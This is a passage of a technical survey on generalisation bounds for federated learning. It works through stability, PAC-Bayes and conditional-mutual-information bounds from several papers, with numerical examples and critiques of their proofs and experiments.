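$$\frac4{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

or 0.021 in the running example.

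The complexity bound is wrong for the class as defined. Φ may be any function with a prescribed mean square over the input distribution, and for continuous features this does not restrict its values at 60,000 particular points. For any given coin tosses, Φ can therefore be 1 on all examples of class c and on every other example with a plus sign, and 0 on the rest. With ten equally common classes, the alignment is then about 0.45, far above the stated limit of 0.004. In the proof, the best Φ depends on the tosses, but the average over tosses is calculated as if Φ were fixed. The limit of $1/\sqrt N$ is correct for a Φ fixed before the data are seen, but the method builds Φ from the training data.

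Their results also conflict with the bound. They assume the rule labels every training example correctly, which makes the training error zero. Their experiment on XGLUE-NC, a set of news articles in five languages, used 50,000 training examples and ten categories. A wrong answer counts as an error in two categories, the true one and the predicted one, so the error rate is half the sum of the ten squared errors. At δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the error rate to 12.6%, but the measured test error was between 17.5% and 17.8%. Unless the test articles come from a different distribution, either the assumption or the complexity bound fails on these data.

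The theorem also assumes that all N examples are IID draws from one pooled distribution. This assumption matters less, because the symmetrisation argument extends to a fixed set of clients with different data distributions.

Held-out data easily gives a valid guarantee for this method. If each of the 100 clients leaves 100 of its 600 examples out of the construction, Φ does not depend on those 10,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the average risk over the clients by the average loss on the held-out examples plus 0.012, with 95% confidence and no complexity term.

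## Bounds that depend on the training algorithm

Some bounds come from analysing the training run to find how much the final model depends on any single example, rather than from covering a whole model class. If the model hardly depends on an example, it can't have fitted that example's peculiarities.

### Algorithmic stability

Take the data of all 100 clients, replace one example z of client k with a fresh example z′ from the same client, and train again with the same starting point and the same random choices. Algorithmic stability measures how little the loss changes. Sun, Niu and Wei (2024), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, use an averaged version. Let ŵ be the model trained on the original data and ŵ′ the model trained with z′ in place of z. The algorithm has on-average stability ε if, for every client and every position in its data,

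$$\mathbb E\,\big|\ell(\hat w,z')-\ell(\hat w',z')\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

This limits the expected out-of-sample gap. The model ŵ was trained without z′, so the mean of $\ell(\hat w,z')$ is the risk of ŵ on client k. The model ŵ′ was trained on z′, and z and z′ have the same distribution, so $\ell(\hat w',z')$ has the same mean as the training loss $\ell(\hat w,z)$. Averaging the difference between these means over all N examples gives the expected out-of-sample gap, which is therefore at most ε. Clients may differ in any way, because each example is replaced only by one from the same client. The argument does not cover clients that did not take part in training.

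Sun and colleagues state the same limit for the average absolute gap, but that limit does not hold in general. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model has ε = 0, yet its training loss still differs from its risk because of sampling noise. This form of stability gives only a bound in expectation.

### How one example spreads through FedAvg

Suppose the loss is convex in w, and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance that w moves. A gradient step of size η ≤ 2/β on the same example then never moves two models further apart. Let every client take part in each of R rounds, with τ local steps on one random example at a time. Let $s_k$ be the most by which the gradients of two of client k's possible examples can differ at the same w. The replacement then has the following effect:

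1. At the start of a round, the server's models in the two training runs are some distance apart, which is zero in the first round. All clients start from these models.
2. The other 99 clients have the same data in both runs, so their local training does not increase the distance.
3. Client k draws the replaced example with probability $1/n_k$ at each step, and when it does, the distance grows by at most $\eta s_k$. Over τ steps this adds at most $\eta\tau s_k/n_k$ on average.
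4. The server gives client k's model the weight $n_k/N$, so the average moves by only $\eta\tau s_k/N$. The client's own sample size cancels.
5. After R rounds, the two final models are on average at most $\eta\tau R\,s_k/N$ apart.

If no gradient is longer than G, then $s_k\le2G$, and the loss changes by at most G times the distance between the models. The expected gap is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\,\eta\tau R\,G^2}{N}.$$

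The number of parameters does not appear. What matters is the total amount of training, $\eta\tau R$, relative to the number of examples.

In logistic regression with two classes and inputs of length at most r, G = r and β = r²/4. If each client's local step sizes add up to 1/(24β) in a round, the most that Sun and colleagues allow in their convergence theorem, the bound is R/(3N), or 0.006 after 1,000 rounds in the running example. But if each client takes 1,200 local steps of size 1/β in every round, the bound grows by 0.16 per round. After five rounds it exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability.

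### Bounds for FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and FedProx

Sun and colleagues replace G with an estimate of the gradients that training actually meets. For FedAvg with a convex loss, they bound the expected distance between the two final models by

$$\frac2N\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\eta\tau(1+\beta\eta\tau)\Big(2G\,D_k+\mathbb E\|\nabla L_{\text{part}}(w_t)\|+\sigma\Big).$$

Here $w_t$ is the server's model at round t, σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of gradients within a client, and $D_k$ is the total variation distance between client k's distribution and the pooled one. The bound depends on how clients differ because a client's average gradient can differ from the pooled gradient by up to $2GD_k$. The pooled gradient shrinks as training converges, so the bound is tighter for algorithms that converge quickly.

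They also analyse FedProx, which pulls each local model towards the server's, and SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step by the difference between the server's gradient and the client's. For convex losses, the three bounds on the gap grow with R as follows, where D is the largest $D_k$ and constants and logarithms are omitted.

| Algorithm | Client difference | Gradients during training | Noise |
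|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | $RD/N$ | $R^{3/4}/N$ | $R\sigma/N$ |
| SCAFFOLD | $R^{1/12}D/N$ | $R^{5/6}/N$ | $R^{1/12}\sigma/N$ |
| FedProx | $RD/N$ | $R^{3/4}/N$ | $R\sigma/N$ |

For FedAvg and FedProx, client difference also slows convergence, which enlarges the gradient term. SCAFFOLD's small powers of R come largely from its step sizes, which the theorem requires to shrink like 1/(t + 1). In the theorem for non-convex losses, FedAvg must also use shrinking steps. The client-difference terms become $R^{1/24}D/N$ for FedAvg and $R^{1/8}D/N$ for SCAFFOLD, so FedAvg now has the smaller power of R. Sun and colleagues warn that such upper bounds are a poor basis for comparing algorithms.

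The non-convex theorem requires these small steps because, without convexity, each step can multiply the distance between two models by 1 + ηβ. With the prescribed step sizes, the product of these factors is about $R^{1/24}$, or only 1.3 after 1,000 rounds. But the sizes of all the local steps in those rounds then add up to 0.31/β, so the theorem guarantees stability for a training run that hardly moves the model. On a quadratic loss with curvature β in its steepest direction, for example, such a run would reduce the error in that direction by about 27%, and by less in all others.

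The heterogeneity term can also be larger than necessary. A client that holds two of the ten digits has $D_k=0.8$, so $2GD_k$ is 1.6G, although no gradient is longer than G. The simple bound $2\eta\tau RG^2/N$ is smaller in this case and doesn't depend on how much the clients differ. The refined bound can improve on it only if $D_k$ is below ½. For the overall gap, the average of $D_k$ over clients can replace the maximum.

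To test the predicted trend, Sun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ten clients. They assigned a fraction ρ of the data by label, two digits per client, and mixed the rest evenly across clients. Each run stopped when the training loss reached a chosen level or after 1,000 steps. For all three algorithms, the absolute difference between test and training loss grew as ρ rose and as the target training loss fell. Some runs with ρ = 0.8 or 1 never reached the lowest targets. The experiment used ordinary training and did not test the bound's size, and its stopping rule matters.

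### More rounds with the same data

In the stability bound, adding rounds also adds training. *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning* (Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues, 2024) instead holds the amount of training fixed and varies only how often the server averages. For R rounds, each client splits its n examples into R separate parts and uses one part per round, possibly reusing it within that round. With n = 600, a single round uses all 600 examples, while ten rounds use 60 each.

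Their general result is a PAC-Bayes bound, which measures how far the data move a random model's distribution from a prior chosen without them. Let $\bar D$ be the average of this movement over all clients and rounds, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each prior may depend on the server's previous model. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap of the random final model is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, at most

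$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar D+\ln\big(\sqrt{2n/R}\,/\delta\big)}{2n/R-1}} .$$

The bound depends only on the average, so some clients may overfit in some rounds if others compensate. The denominator contains the number of examples per client and round rather than N, so even with $\bar D=0$ the bound rises from 0.07 for one round to 0.21 for ten. Whether the whole bound rises with R depends on how quickly $\bar D$ falls when each local model is trained on less data.

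A more explicit result concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes with a hyperplane and try to leave a margin θ on either side. Sefidgaran and colleagues approximate each local model by a coarser one that takes few bits to describe, and track how the approximation error passes through later rounds. Suppose that two models that start a round a distance 1 apart end it at most q apart. For inputs of length at most r, the bound on the expected gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

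$$\frac{r}{\theta K\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^R q^{2(R-t)}} .$$

The factor 1/K is better than the usual $1/\sqrt K$ because an error in one client's model changes the average by only 1/K of that error. The sum adds up the error left from each round at the end of training. If q is fixed below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − q²), so the bound would level off as the number of rounds grows.

But if the total number of local steps is fixed, q rises with the number of rounds, because each round has fewer steps in which two models can move closer together. If the whole run multiplies an initial distance between them by c, and every step contributes equally, then $q=c^{1/R}$ and the sum eventually grows in proportion to R. With c = 0.01, the bound is 1.3 times its one-round value at ten rounds and 3.4 times at 100. If every round brings new examples, the bound instead tends to zero as R grows for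 a fixed q below 1.

The stability bound does not predict this rise, because $2\eta\tau RG^2/N$ stays the same when a fixed number of steps is split into more rounds. The two results don't contradict each other, since both are upper bounds, but only an experiment can show whether the generalisation gap itself grows.

Sefidgaran and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell the digits 1 and 6 apart, with 100 examples per client and 10, 20 or 50 clients. Over 100 repetitions, the average gap grew with R for every number of clients. They kept the data and the number of local steps fixed, so longer training can't explain the increase. The gap also grew in a second experiment, which trained ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. These clients reused their data over many passes, which the main theorem does not allow. An extension of the theorem covers reused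 data by adding terms for how much the model already depends on the examples.

### The smallest gap is not the smallest risk

A model averaged only once may have a small generalisation gap because it fits the training data badly. In the experiments of Sefidgaran and colleagues, more frequent communication lowered the training loss but widened the gap. The risk, which is the sum of the two, hardly fell after five rounds for the support vector machines, although the training loss continued to fall. For ResNet-56, the risk was lowest at about 100 rounds and then began to rise.

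Less frequent communication can improve predictions as well as reduce network traffic, but only up to a point. Sefidgaran and colleagues state that a single round does not minimise risk. Their theorem does not give the best number of rounds, which also depends on how quickly the training loss falls. A server can find this number by comparing finished models on held-out data.

### Averaging once and averaging layers separately

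*Differentiated Aggregation to Improve Generalization in Federated Learning*, by Gholami and Seferoglu, relates the gap of an averaged model to the gaps of the local ones. In the one-round theorem, each client finds the exact minimum of its own training loss, and the server averages the results. The loss must be β-smooth and μ-strongly convex. Write κ = β/μ. Let g be the expected gap of a client's own model, and let h be the expected increase in that client's training loss when the average replaces its own model. If all K clients have equal weights and the same g and h, the expected gap of the average is at most

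$$\frac{\kappa\,g}{K^2}+\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{K}\sqrt{g\,h}.$$

Gholami and Seferoglu treat h as a measure of how non-IID the clients are. For IID clients, they keep only the left-hand term and conclude that averaging divides the gap by K². This conclusion is too optimistic because h is not zero when clients share a distribution but have different samples.

Estimating a mean with squared loss $(w-z)^2$ shows that averaging over K clients divides the gap by K, not K². If examples have variance 1, one client's estimate from 600 examples has an expected gap of 2/600, and the average of 100 such estimates has a gap of 2/60,000. With the correct h of about 1/600, the theorem gives a bound of 0.000047, close to the true gap of 0.000033.

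If the clients instead have different means, with a variance of 1 between clients, each example still contributes 1/N to the estimate, so the gap for new data from the same clients stays at 2/60,000. But the average fits each client much worse, which increases the training loss and raises h to about 1 and the bound to 0.0012, about 35 times the gap.

The multi-round theorem bounds the average of the gaps in individual rounds, each measured on that round's examples, rather than the gap of the final model on all the data. (The printed definition uses the model from the start of the round. Its expected gap on fresh examples would be zero, so the authors presumably mean the model at the end.) The bound has the same form as before, but with

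$$g\approx\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\tau}$$

up to constants and logarithms, where C is the complexity of the model class, m is the number of examples per client and round, and σ² limits the variance of the gradients. The term σ²/(μτ) also appears next to h. More local steps use more examples and bring each client closer to its minimum, which lowers g. They also let the local models drift apart, which raises h.

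Gholami and Seferoglu's algorithm, FedALS, is based on this trade-off. When they trained a ResNet-20 with FedAvg on five clients with two CIFAR-10 classes each, the early layers differed less between clients than the final ones. FedALS therefore averages the final layers often and the early ones, which extract general features, less often. The server averaged the final layer every five steps in the following test, which used non-IID data:

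| Early layers averaged every | SVHN accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Parameters sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps (FedAvg) | 70.1% | 46.5% | 2.34 billion |
| 25 steps | 81.1% | 52.0% | 0.47 billion |
| 50 steps | 81.2% | 52.2% | 0.24 billion |
| 125 steps | 72.0% | 38.1% | 0.10 billion |
| 500 steps | 58.4% | 28.2% | 0.03 billion |

Accuracy was highest at intermediate frequencies, as the trade-off predicts. But another experiment varied where to split the network, at intervals of 5 and 50 steps, and its best results were only 71.1% on SVHN and 46.9% on CIFAR-10. These are almost the same as FedAvg's results in the table, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The results are also test accuracies without training losses, so they don't show whether FedALS reduced the generalisation gap or simply trained better.

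### Do differences between clients widen the gap?

The bounds of Sun and colleagues and of Gholami and Seferoglu rise as clients become more different, but Kavian, Chor and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning*, find that the generalisation gap falls. Their definition of the gap does not explain the disagreement, because they also compare risk with training loss for a fixed set of clients, averaged over datasets, although for support vector machines they count training examples inside the margin as errors.

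Kavian and colleagues study a single round, in which the server averages the clients' finished models. Their general bound is $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ is the conditional mutual information between a client's model and its training data, averaged over clients. This quantity measures how much can be inferred from the model about which of two candidate examples the client used. The bound does not make explicit how differences between clients affect it, so they derive that effect for support vector machines.

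They place the inputs in several balls and compare two ways of giving them to clients, with the same overall mix. Either each client draws from a single ball, or every client draws from all the balls. The bound grows with the size of the region that one client's data cover, so it is smaller in the first case. The difference can be slight. For 50 clients with 1,000 examples each and six balls of radius 1 whose centres are a distance 1 apart, the formula without constants gives 0.074 in the first case and 0.078 in the second.

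In this comparison, clients become more different because each one covers a smaller region. If they move further apart while their regions stay the same size, the bound does not fall, and it can rise slightly because it includes a logarithm of the distance from the origin.

The expected gap can again be calculated exactly for mean estimation. Let the pooled data have variance 2, half of it between clients and half within them. If every client draws from the whole pool, each example has variance 2 around its client's mean and the expected gap is 4/N. If every client draws only from its own part, the variance is 1 and the gap is 2/N. The excess risk also halves, from 2/N to 1/N, because the sample can't contain too many examples of one kind by chance. Survey researchers prefer to interview a fixed number of people from each region for the same reason.

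The stability argument leads to the same conclusion when it bounds the change in the gradient directly. Replacing an example changes the gradient by the difference between the gradients at two examples from the same client, which is at most $s_k$. This is smaller for narrower clients because their examples are more similar. Sun and colleagues instead use twice an upper bound on the norm of a single gradient, which ignores the cancellation between the two gradients and introduces $D_k$. Because $D_k$ enters through this looser step, the rise in their bound is not evidence that the generalisation gap rises.

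Sun and colleagues did find a rising gap in their experiment, but Kavian and colleagues attribute this to the stopping rule. Kavian and colleagues trained convolutional networks with two clients and two classes, and varied how unevenly the clients shared the classes. When they trained for a fixed number of rounds, 150 on CIFAR-10 or 300 on MNIST, the gap was smaller for more uneven splits. When they stopped each run at a fixed training error of 5% or 10%, as Sun and colleagues had stopped at a fixed training loss, the gap was larger for more uneven splits. The runs with more uneven splits needed more rounds to reach that error, and the gap grows with the number of rounds.

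At equal training error, a larger generalisation gap means a larger test error, so the results of Sun and colleagues still show that uneven labels made the final model worse at a given training loss. Comparing models after a fixed number of rounds has a different weakness, because non-IID data slow training, and a model that has fitted its training data less closely can have a smaller gap for that reason alone. Kavian and colleagues limited this effect by choosing enough rounds to bring the training loss below a small threshold at every level of unevenness, but this does not make the losses equal.

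They also do not claim that heterogeneity lowers the total risk. If heterogeneous clients lead to a training error of 6% and a gap of 2 points, the risk is 8%, which is worse than the 5% risk from a training error of 1% and a gap of 4 points. Kavian and colleagues use their own experiment on synthetic data to show that a higher training loss can outweigh the smaller gap.

Sefidgaran and colleagues found a similar result in another test, where the gap was smaller and the training loss higher when they added noise to the images of a fifth of the clients. This comparison is less clear because the noise changed both the pooled data and the differences between clients, and either could be the cause.

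Shen, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning*, study differences between clients' models rather than their data, measured by how far the local models drift apart during training. They conclude that this drift mainly affects the generalisation bound and has little influence on the optimisation error. Their algorithm, FedInit, counteracts the drift by starting each client's training from the server's model, shifted slightly away from that client's last local model. Their conclusion concerns upper bounds, and non-IID data can still slow optimisation, as McMahan and colleagues' digit experiments showed.

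### Whether neural networks meet the conditions

| Result | Loss | Rounds | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, convex | Convex, smooth, bounded gradients | Any number | All clients take part; small steps |
| Sun and colleagues, non-convex | Smooth, bounded gradients | Any number | Shrinking steps for FedAvg and SCAFFOLD |
| Sefidgaran and colleagues, general | Bounded, or with rare large values | Any number | Each example used in one round only |
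| Sefidgaran and colleagues, support vector machines | Classification error with a margin | Any number | Linear model; many clients; limits on how local training spreads errors |
| Gholami and Seferoglu | Strongly convex, smooth | One, or an average over rounds | Exact local minimum for one round; no reuse of examples for several |
| Kavian and colleagues, general | Between 0 and 1 | One | Server averages the models |
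| Kavian and colleagues, support vector machines | Classification error with a margin | One | Linear model; known regions or distributions for the inputs |

Ordinary neural networks do not have a convex loss. With a convex loss, the average of two models can't have a higher loss than the worse of the two, but McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers trained from different starting points and got a model with a higher loss than either. The loss is even more clearly not strongly convex, because a strongly convex loss has at most one minimum and a neural network's loss usually has many. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights, for example, gives different parameters for the same network.

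Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, violate the smoothness condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. Networks with smooth activations can satisfy it within a bounded region of parameters, but β may be very large, and Sun and colleagues' theorem then requires very small steps. The gradient condition is easier to meet because it only has to hold for the models reached during training.

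The general bounds of Sefidgaran and colleagues and of Kavian and colleagues do not require convexity or smoothness. They apply to a neural network's error rate if training follows the stated scheme, but they are informative only if their divergence or information terms are small enough for that network.

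## Bounds computed on trained models

Getting a number from a divergence or information term requires evaluating it for a particular network. Evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound requires only one training run and its data, whereas bounds based on conditional mutual information (CMI) require many runs and additional data. CMI bounds also describe the training algorithm rather than one model.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

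A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random predictor. The learner outputs a probability distribution Q over models, called the posterior, and draws a fresh model w from Q for each prediction. It must also fix a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the data. Despite their names, the two need not be linked by Bayes' theorem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

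$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} .$$

It is zero if Q = P, and it is large if Q concentrates on models that were improbable under P. Let L(Q) and $\hat L(Q)$ be the averages of risk and empirical risk over Q. David McAllester introduced the bound in the late 1990s. In a common form, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

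Suppose the KL divergence is 5,000 and δ = 0.05. With all 60,000 examples, the square root is about 0.20. With one client's 600 examples, it is about 2.0, which makes the bound vacuous. In both cases the logarithm adds less than 10 to the 5,000, so the KL divergence accounts for nearly all of the sum.

For a neural network, P and Q are usually normal distributions. If P adds noise of standard deviation s to each initial weight and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight, then

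$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|\hat w-w_0\|^2}{2s^2},$$

where $w_0$ is the vector of initial weights and ŵ the vector of trained ones. A KL divergence of 5,000 means that training moved the weights by a distance of 100s, however many weights there are. But the network has to classify well with noise on every weight. More noise lowers the KL divergence and usually raises $\hat L(Q)$.

The proof has three steps:

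1. For a fixed model w and a fixed λ > 0, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of $e^{\lambda(L(w)-\hat L(w))}$ over datasets to $e^{\lambda^2/(8N)}$.
2. P does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds for the average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual dataset is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8N)}/\delta$, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The average of any function over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential over P. Applying this to $\lambda(L(w)-\hat L(w))$ gives

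$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8N} .$$

With the best λ, the last two terms become a square root like the one above. The bound requires a λ that does not depend on the data, so choosing λ after seeing the data adds a small logarithmic term.

Like the Rademacher bound, this bound requires the examples to be independent but allows them to come from different distributions. If all clients use the same Q, it therefore holds for new data from any fixed set of clients.

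### One posterior per client

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated PAC-Bayesian Learning on Non-IID Data*, give each client k its own prior $P_k$ and posterior $Q_k$. The server combines the posteriors with weights $p_k$ that sum to 1. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\|P_k)+\ln(M/\delta)}{2Kn}},$$

where M is the number of values of λ they choose from. If each of the 100 clients has a KL divergence of 5,000, this again comes to about 0.20.

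That bound is too small to be correct for separate posteriors. Clients that train entirely alone have the same expected average gap regardless of how many there are, yet the formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. The mistake is in the third step of the proof. With K separate models, this step needs the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all K and their joint prior, which is the plain sum $\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\|P_k)$. Using the sum gives 2.0, the same as for a client on its own. The printed formula is correct if all clients share one prior and one posterior.

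Zhao and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks, in which every weight has a mean and a variance, with ten clients on CIFAR-10 and on MedMNIST, a collection of medical images. At 95% confidence, the measured gap stayed below the complexity term throughout training. The complexity term fell when they used 20 and then 50 clients, but the K in its denominator could cause this even if the gap stayed the same. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but they trained with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

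With a prior fixed before training and equal amounts of data per client, the models reached 53.5% accuracy on MedMNIST and 50.9% on CIFAR-10. Updating the prior during training raised accuracy to 77.1% and 84.4%, respectively. But the theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the training data, so the bound does not apply to the more accurate models.

### Learning a prior from other clients

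A client can use a prior learned from data other than its own. *Personalized Federated Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Achituve, Shamsian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to clients that arrive after training. The existing clients learn a shared network that turns images into features. A new client leaves the network unchanged and fits only a Gaussian process classifier, which starts from a distribution over functions of these features and updates it on the client's examples. The starting distribution is a valid prior because the new client's data did not influence it.

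They use a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes bound. Let kl(q‖p) be the KL divergence between two biased coins, one showing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}\delta}{n},$$

and the largest L(Q) that satisfies this is the guarantee. (Their printed formula adds the training error a second time, which makes it looser but still valid.) For example, suppose a client with 600 examples has a training error of 2%, a KL divergence of 20 and δ = 0.01. The guarantee is then an error of at most about 10%. Relaxing the same inequality to a square root gives 18%.

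The KL divergence can be this small because it compares only the values that the prior and posterior functions take on the client's n training examples, not the network's weights.

To test the bound, Achituve and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with two classes each, trained the network on 90 of them and used the other ten as new clients. Each new client fitted its classifier with four different amounts of data. At δ = 0.01, the bound exceeded the test error in all 40 cases, and bound and error were strongly correlated. The bound values are estimates because the KL divergence has no closed form here, so they approximated it by sampling.

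They describe the bounds as non-vacuous. But the guarantee in the form above can never exceed 1, so for clients with two classes it is better to compare it with the 50% error of random guessing.

Unlike bounds on $L_{\text{pop}}$, this one does not require the new client to resemble the others. If the shared features do not suit the client's images, its training error or KL divergence will be high, and the client can detect this before relying on the classifier. The guarantee covers only that client, which must first collect labelled examples.

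### Priors under differential privacy

Existing clients have a harder problem, because the shared prior depends on their data. Each client could reserve half of its data for learning the prior, but that leaves less for the posterior. Boroujeni, Krause and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models*, use differential privacy instead. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A prior produced by such an algorithm depends only weakly on each example, so a corrected PAC-Bayes bound still holds. The correction adds

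$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(4/\delta)}2}+\ln2$$

to the KL divergence. With n = 600, δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the bound on the gap is 0.05 for a data-independent prior even if the posterior equals the prior. The correction raises it to 0.09 for ε = 0.1 and to 0.53 for ε = 1. More data alone cannot bring it below ε/2.

Their server learns a hyper-posterior, a distribution over priors, rather than a single prior, and each client draws its prior from this distribution. This helps when clients fall into distinct groups, such as houses with solar panels facing east or west. One bound covers the average existing client, and a looser one covers new clients from the same meta-distribution.

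Boroujeni and colleagues do not report a computed value for either bound, but part of the first is easy to work out. In their experiments, they set the parameter that corresponds to λ for one client equal to n. For losses between 0 and 1, this adds 1/8 to the bound, however much data there is. They acknowledge that this choice prevents the gap between the bound and the training loss from vanishing, and explain that it simplifies the computation. The confidence term is $\ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt K$, or 0.30 for 100 clients, so the bound is at least 0.42 before adding the training loss and KL divergence.

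The algorithm they ran has no guarantee. It approximates the hyper-posterior with a small set of priors, and because the approximation is deterministic, it loses the differential privacy that the theory requires. They acknowledge that the bounds no longer hold for it, and rely on the approximation being close to the ideal hyper-posterior.

The method still reached 94.2% accuracy in a test with 40 writers and 20 digit images from each, compared with 88.1% for FedAvg and 81.9% for clients that trained alone. Adding noise during training would restore privacy, but on a small artificial dataset the prediction error rose as the privacy requirement became stricter.

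### Paired clients and paired examples

Wang and colleagues extend CMI bounds to both levels of federated sampling with a thought experiment:

1. Draw 2K clients from the meta-distribution and arrange them in K pairs. A fair coin $V_k$ decides which client in pair k takes part in training.
2. Give each client n pairs of examples. For each pair, a fair coin $U_{k,i}$ decides which example is for training and which is for testing.
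3. Train a model ŵ on the selected examples of the selected clients.
4. Show an observer the model and the candidate data, but not the coin that the observer has to guess.

The mutual information I between the model and a coin measures how much the model tells the observer about that coin. It is 0 if the model gives no clue and ln 2, about 0.69, if it gives the coin away. For losses between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the expected total gap is at most

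$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\sqrt{2I(\hat w;V_k)}\;+\;\frac1{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\sqrt{2I(\hat w;U_{k,i})} .$$

The sum over clients bounds the participation gap, and the double sum bounds the out-of-sample gap. In both sums, I is calculated for fixed candidate data, and the expectation is over those data. The double sum also fixes the choice of client.

If the model is independent of a coin, its average losses on the two candidates do not depend on which one the coin selected, so the expected difference between test and training loss is zero. Dependence, measured by I, can shift this expected difference by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. An observer who guesses each coin correctly 55% of the time has about 0.005 of information per coin, which gives a bound of 0.1. If every coin can be determined from the model, each term is 1.18 and the bound is vacuous.

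When all clients share one distribution, the participation gap vanishes, but the client term need not, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state. An observer who has seen the data of both candidate clients may still be able to tell whose examples the model has fitted.

Nobody can estimate the information in a million weights directly, so Wang and colleagues also derive two bounds that use only the model's losses. The first, which they call the square-root bound, replaces the model with the difference between its losses on the two candidates. For classification errors, this difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a modest number of runs can give an estimate. The second, the fast-rate bound, has no square root but multiplies the training error by a constant greater than 1.

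Whether the square-root or the fast-rate bound is tighter depends on the training error. Suppose a model makes no training errors and gets each unseen example from the same clients wrong with probability 2%. The loss difference then reveals 2% of the coin flips, so I is 0.02 ln 2, and the square-root bound on the out-of-sample gap is 0.17. The fast-rate bound uses the loss on one candidate, which carries about 0.0070 nats of information, and multiplies this by 2/ln 2 to get 0.0201, almost exactly the true gap of 0.02. When the training error is high, the constant multiplying it in the fast-rate bound can outweigh this advantage.

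### The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with FedAvg for 300 rounds, each with five local passes over the data. The MNIST network had about 170,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about a million. They divided the images by label as McMahan and colleagues had, with two shards per client. In one set of experiments, 50 of 100 candidate clients took part, with 10 to 250 examples each. In the other, they varied the number of participants from 10 to 50.

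For each setting they drew the candidates and the client coins three times, and for each draw they tossed the example coins 15 times. That makes 45 training runs per setting and 720 in total.

Both bounds were below 1 in every setting, and Wang and colleagues describe them as "numerically very close" to the measured gap. Both also tracked the gap as the number of clients or examples changed. The fast-rate bound was much tighter on MNIST, where the training error was small, while the square-root bound was tighter in most settings on CIFAR-10, where the training error was larger. This pattern is expected from the example above.

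The estimates are rough because each information value for an example coin comes from 15 runs. Raw frequencies from so few runs tend to overstate information. For two unrelated fair coins tossed 15 times, the estimated shared information is about 0.03, although the true value is 0.

These bounds assess the training algorithm and do not certify any particular trained model. They apply to the average gap over repeated training, so any one of the 45 models could have a larger gap. The construction also needs four times as much data as a single training run uses. For 100 participants with 600 examples each, it needs 200 candidate clients with 1,200 examples each, or 240,000 examples in all. Anyone who has the losses on the unused examples can average them to estimate the gap directly. The close agreement supports the theory, but the bound did not predict the gap from training data alone.

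Wang and colleagues also prove a high-probability version of the bound. With 100 participating clients, 600 examples per client and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.34 even if the model contains no information about the coins.

### From privacy to generalisation

Differential privacy limits how well the observer can guess, so it also limits the gap. If training is ε-differentially private for single examples, the observer guesses an example coin correctly with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, or about ½ + ε/4 for small ε. The out-of-sample part of the bound is then at most about ε/2, which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1. The participation gap has a similar limit if the privacy guarantee covers replacing a whole client.

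Wang and colleagues state a stronger result, in which the two parts also shrink like $1/\sqrt K$ and $1/\sqrt n$. For ε = 0.1 and n = 600, their out-of-sample part is 0.006. The result requires a much stricter kind of privacy, in which ε limits the effect of replacing all of a client's examples at once. For the participation part, ε must limit the effect of replacing the data of all clients, and a model that changes so little when all its data change cannot have learned much from them.

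The faster rate fails under the usual definition. Suppose each label is set by a coin toss, and the learner assigns a random label to every possible image, slightly favouring the given label for images in the training set. With ε = 0.1, this can make the training error 2.5 percentage points lower than the error on new images, and the gap does not shrink as n grows.

### Comparing federated and centralised training

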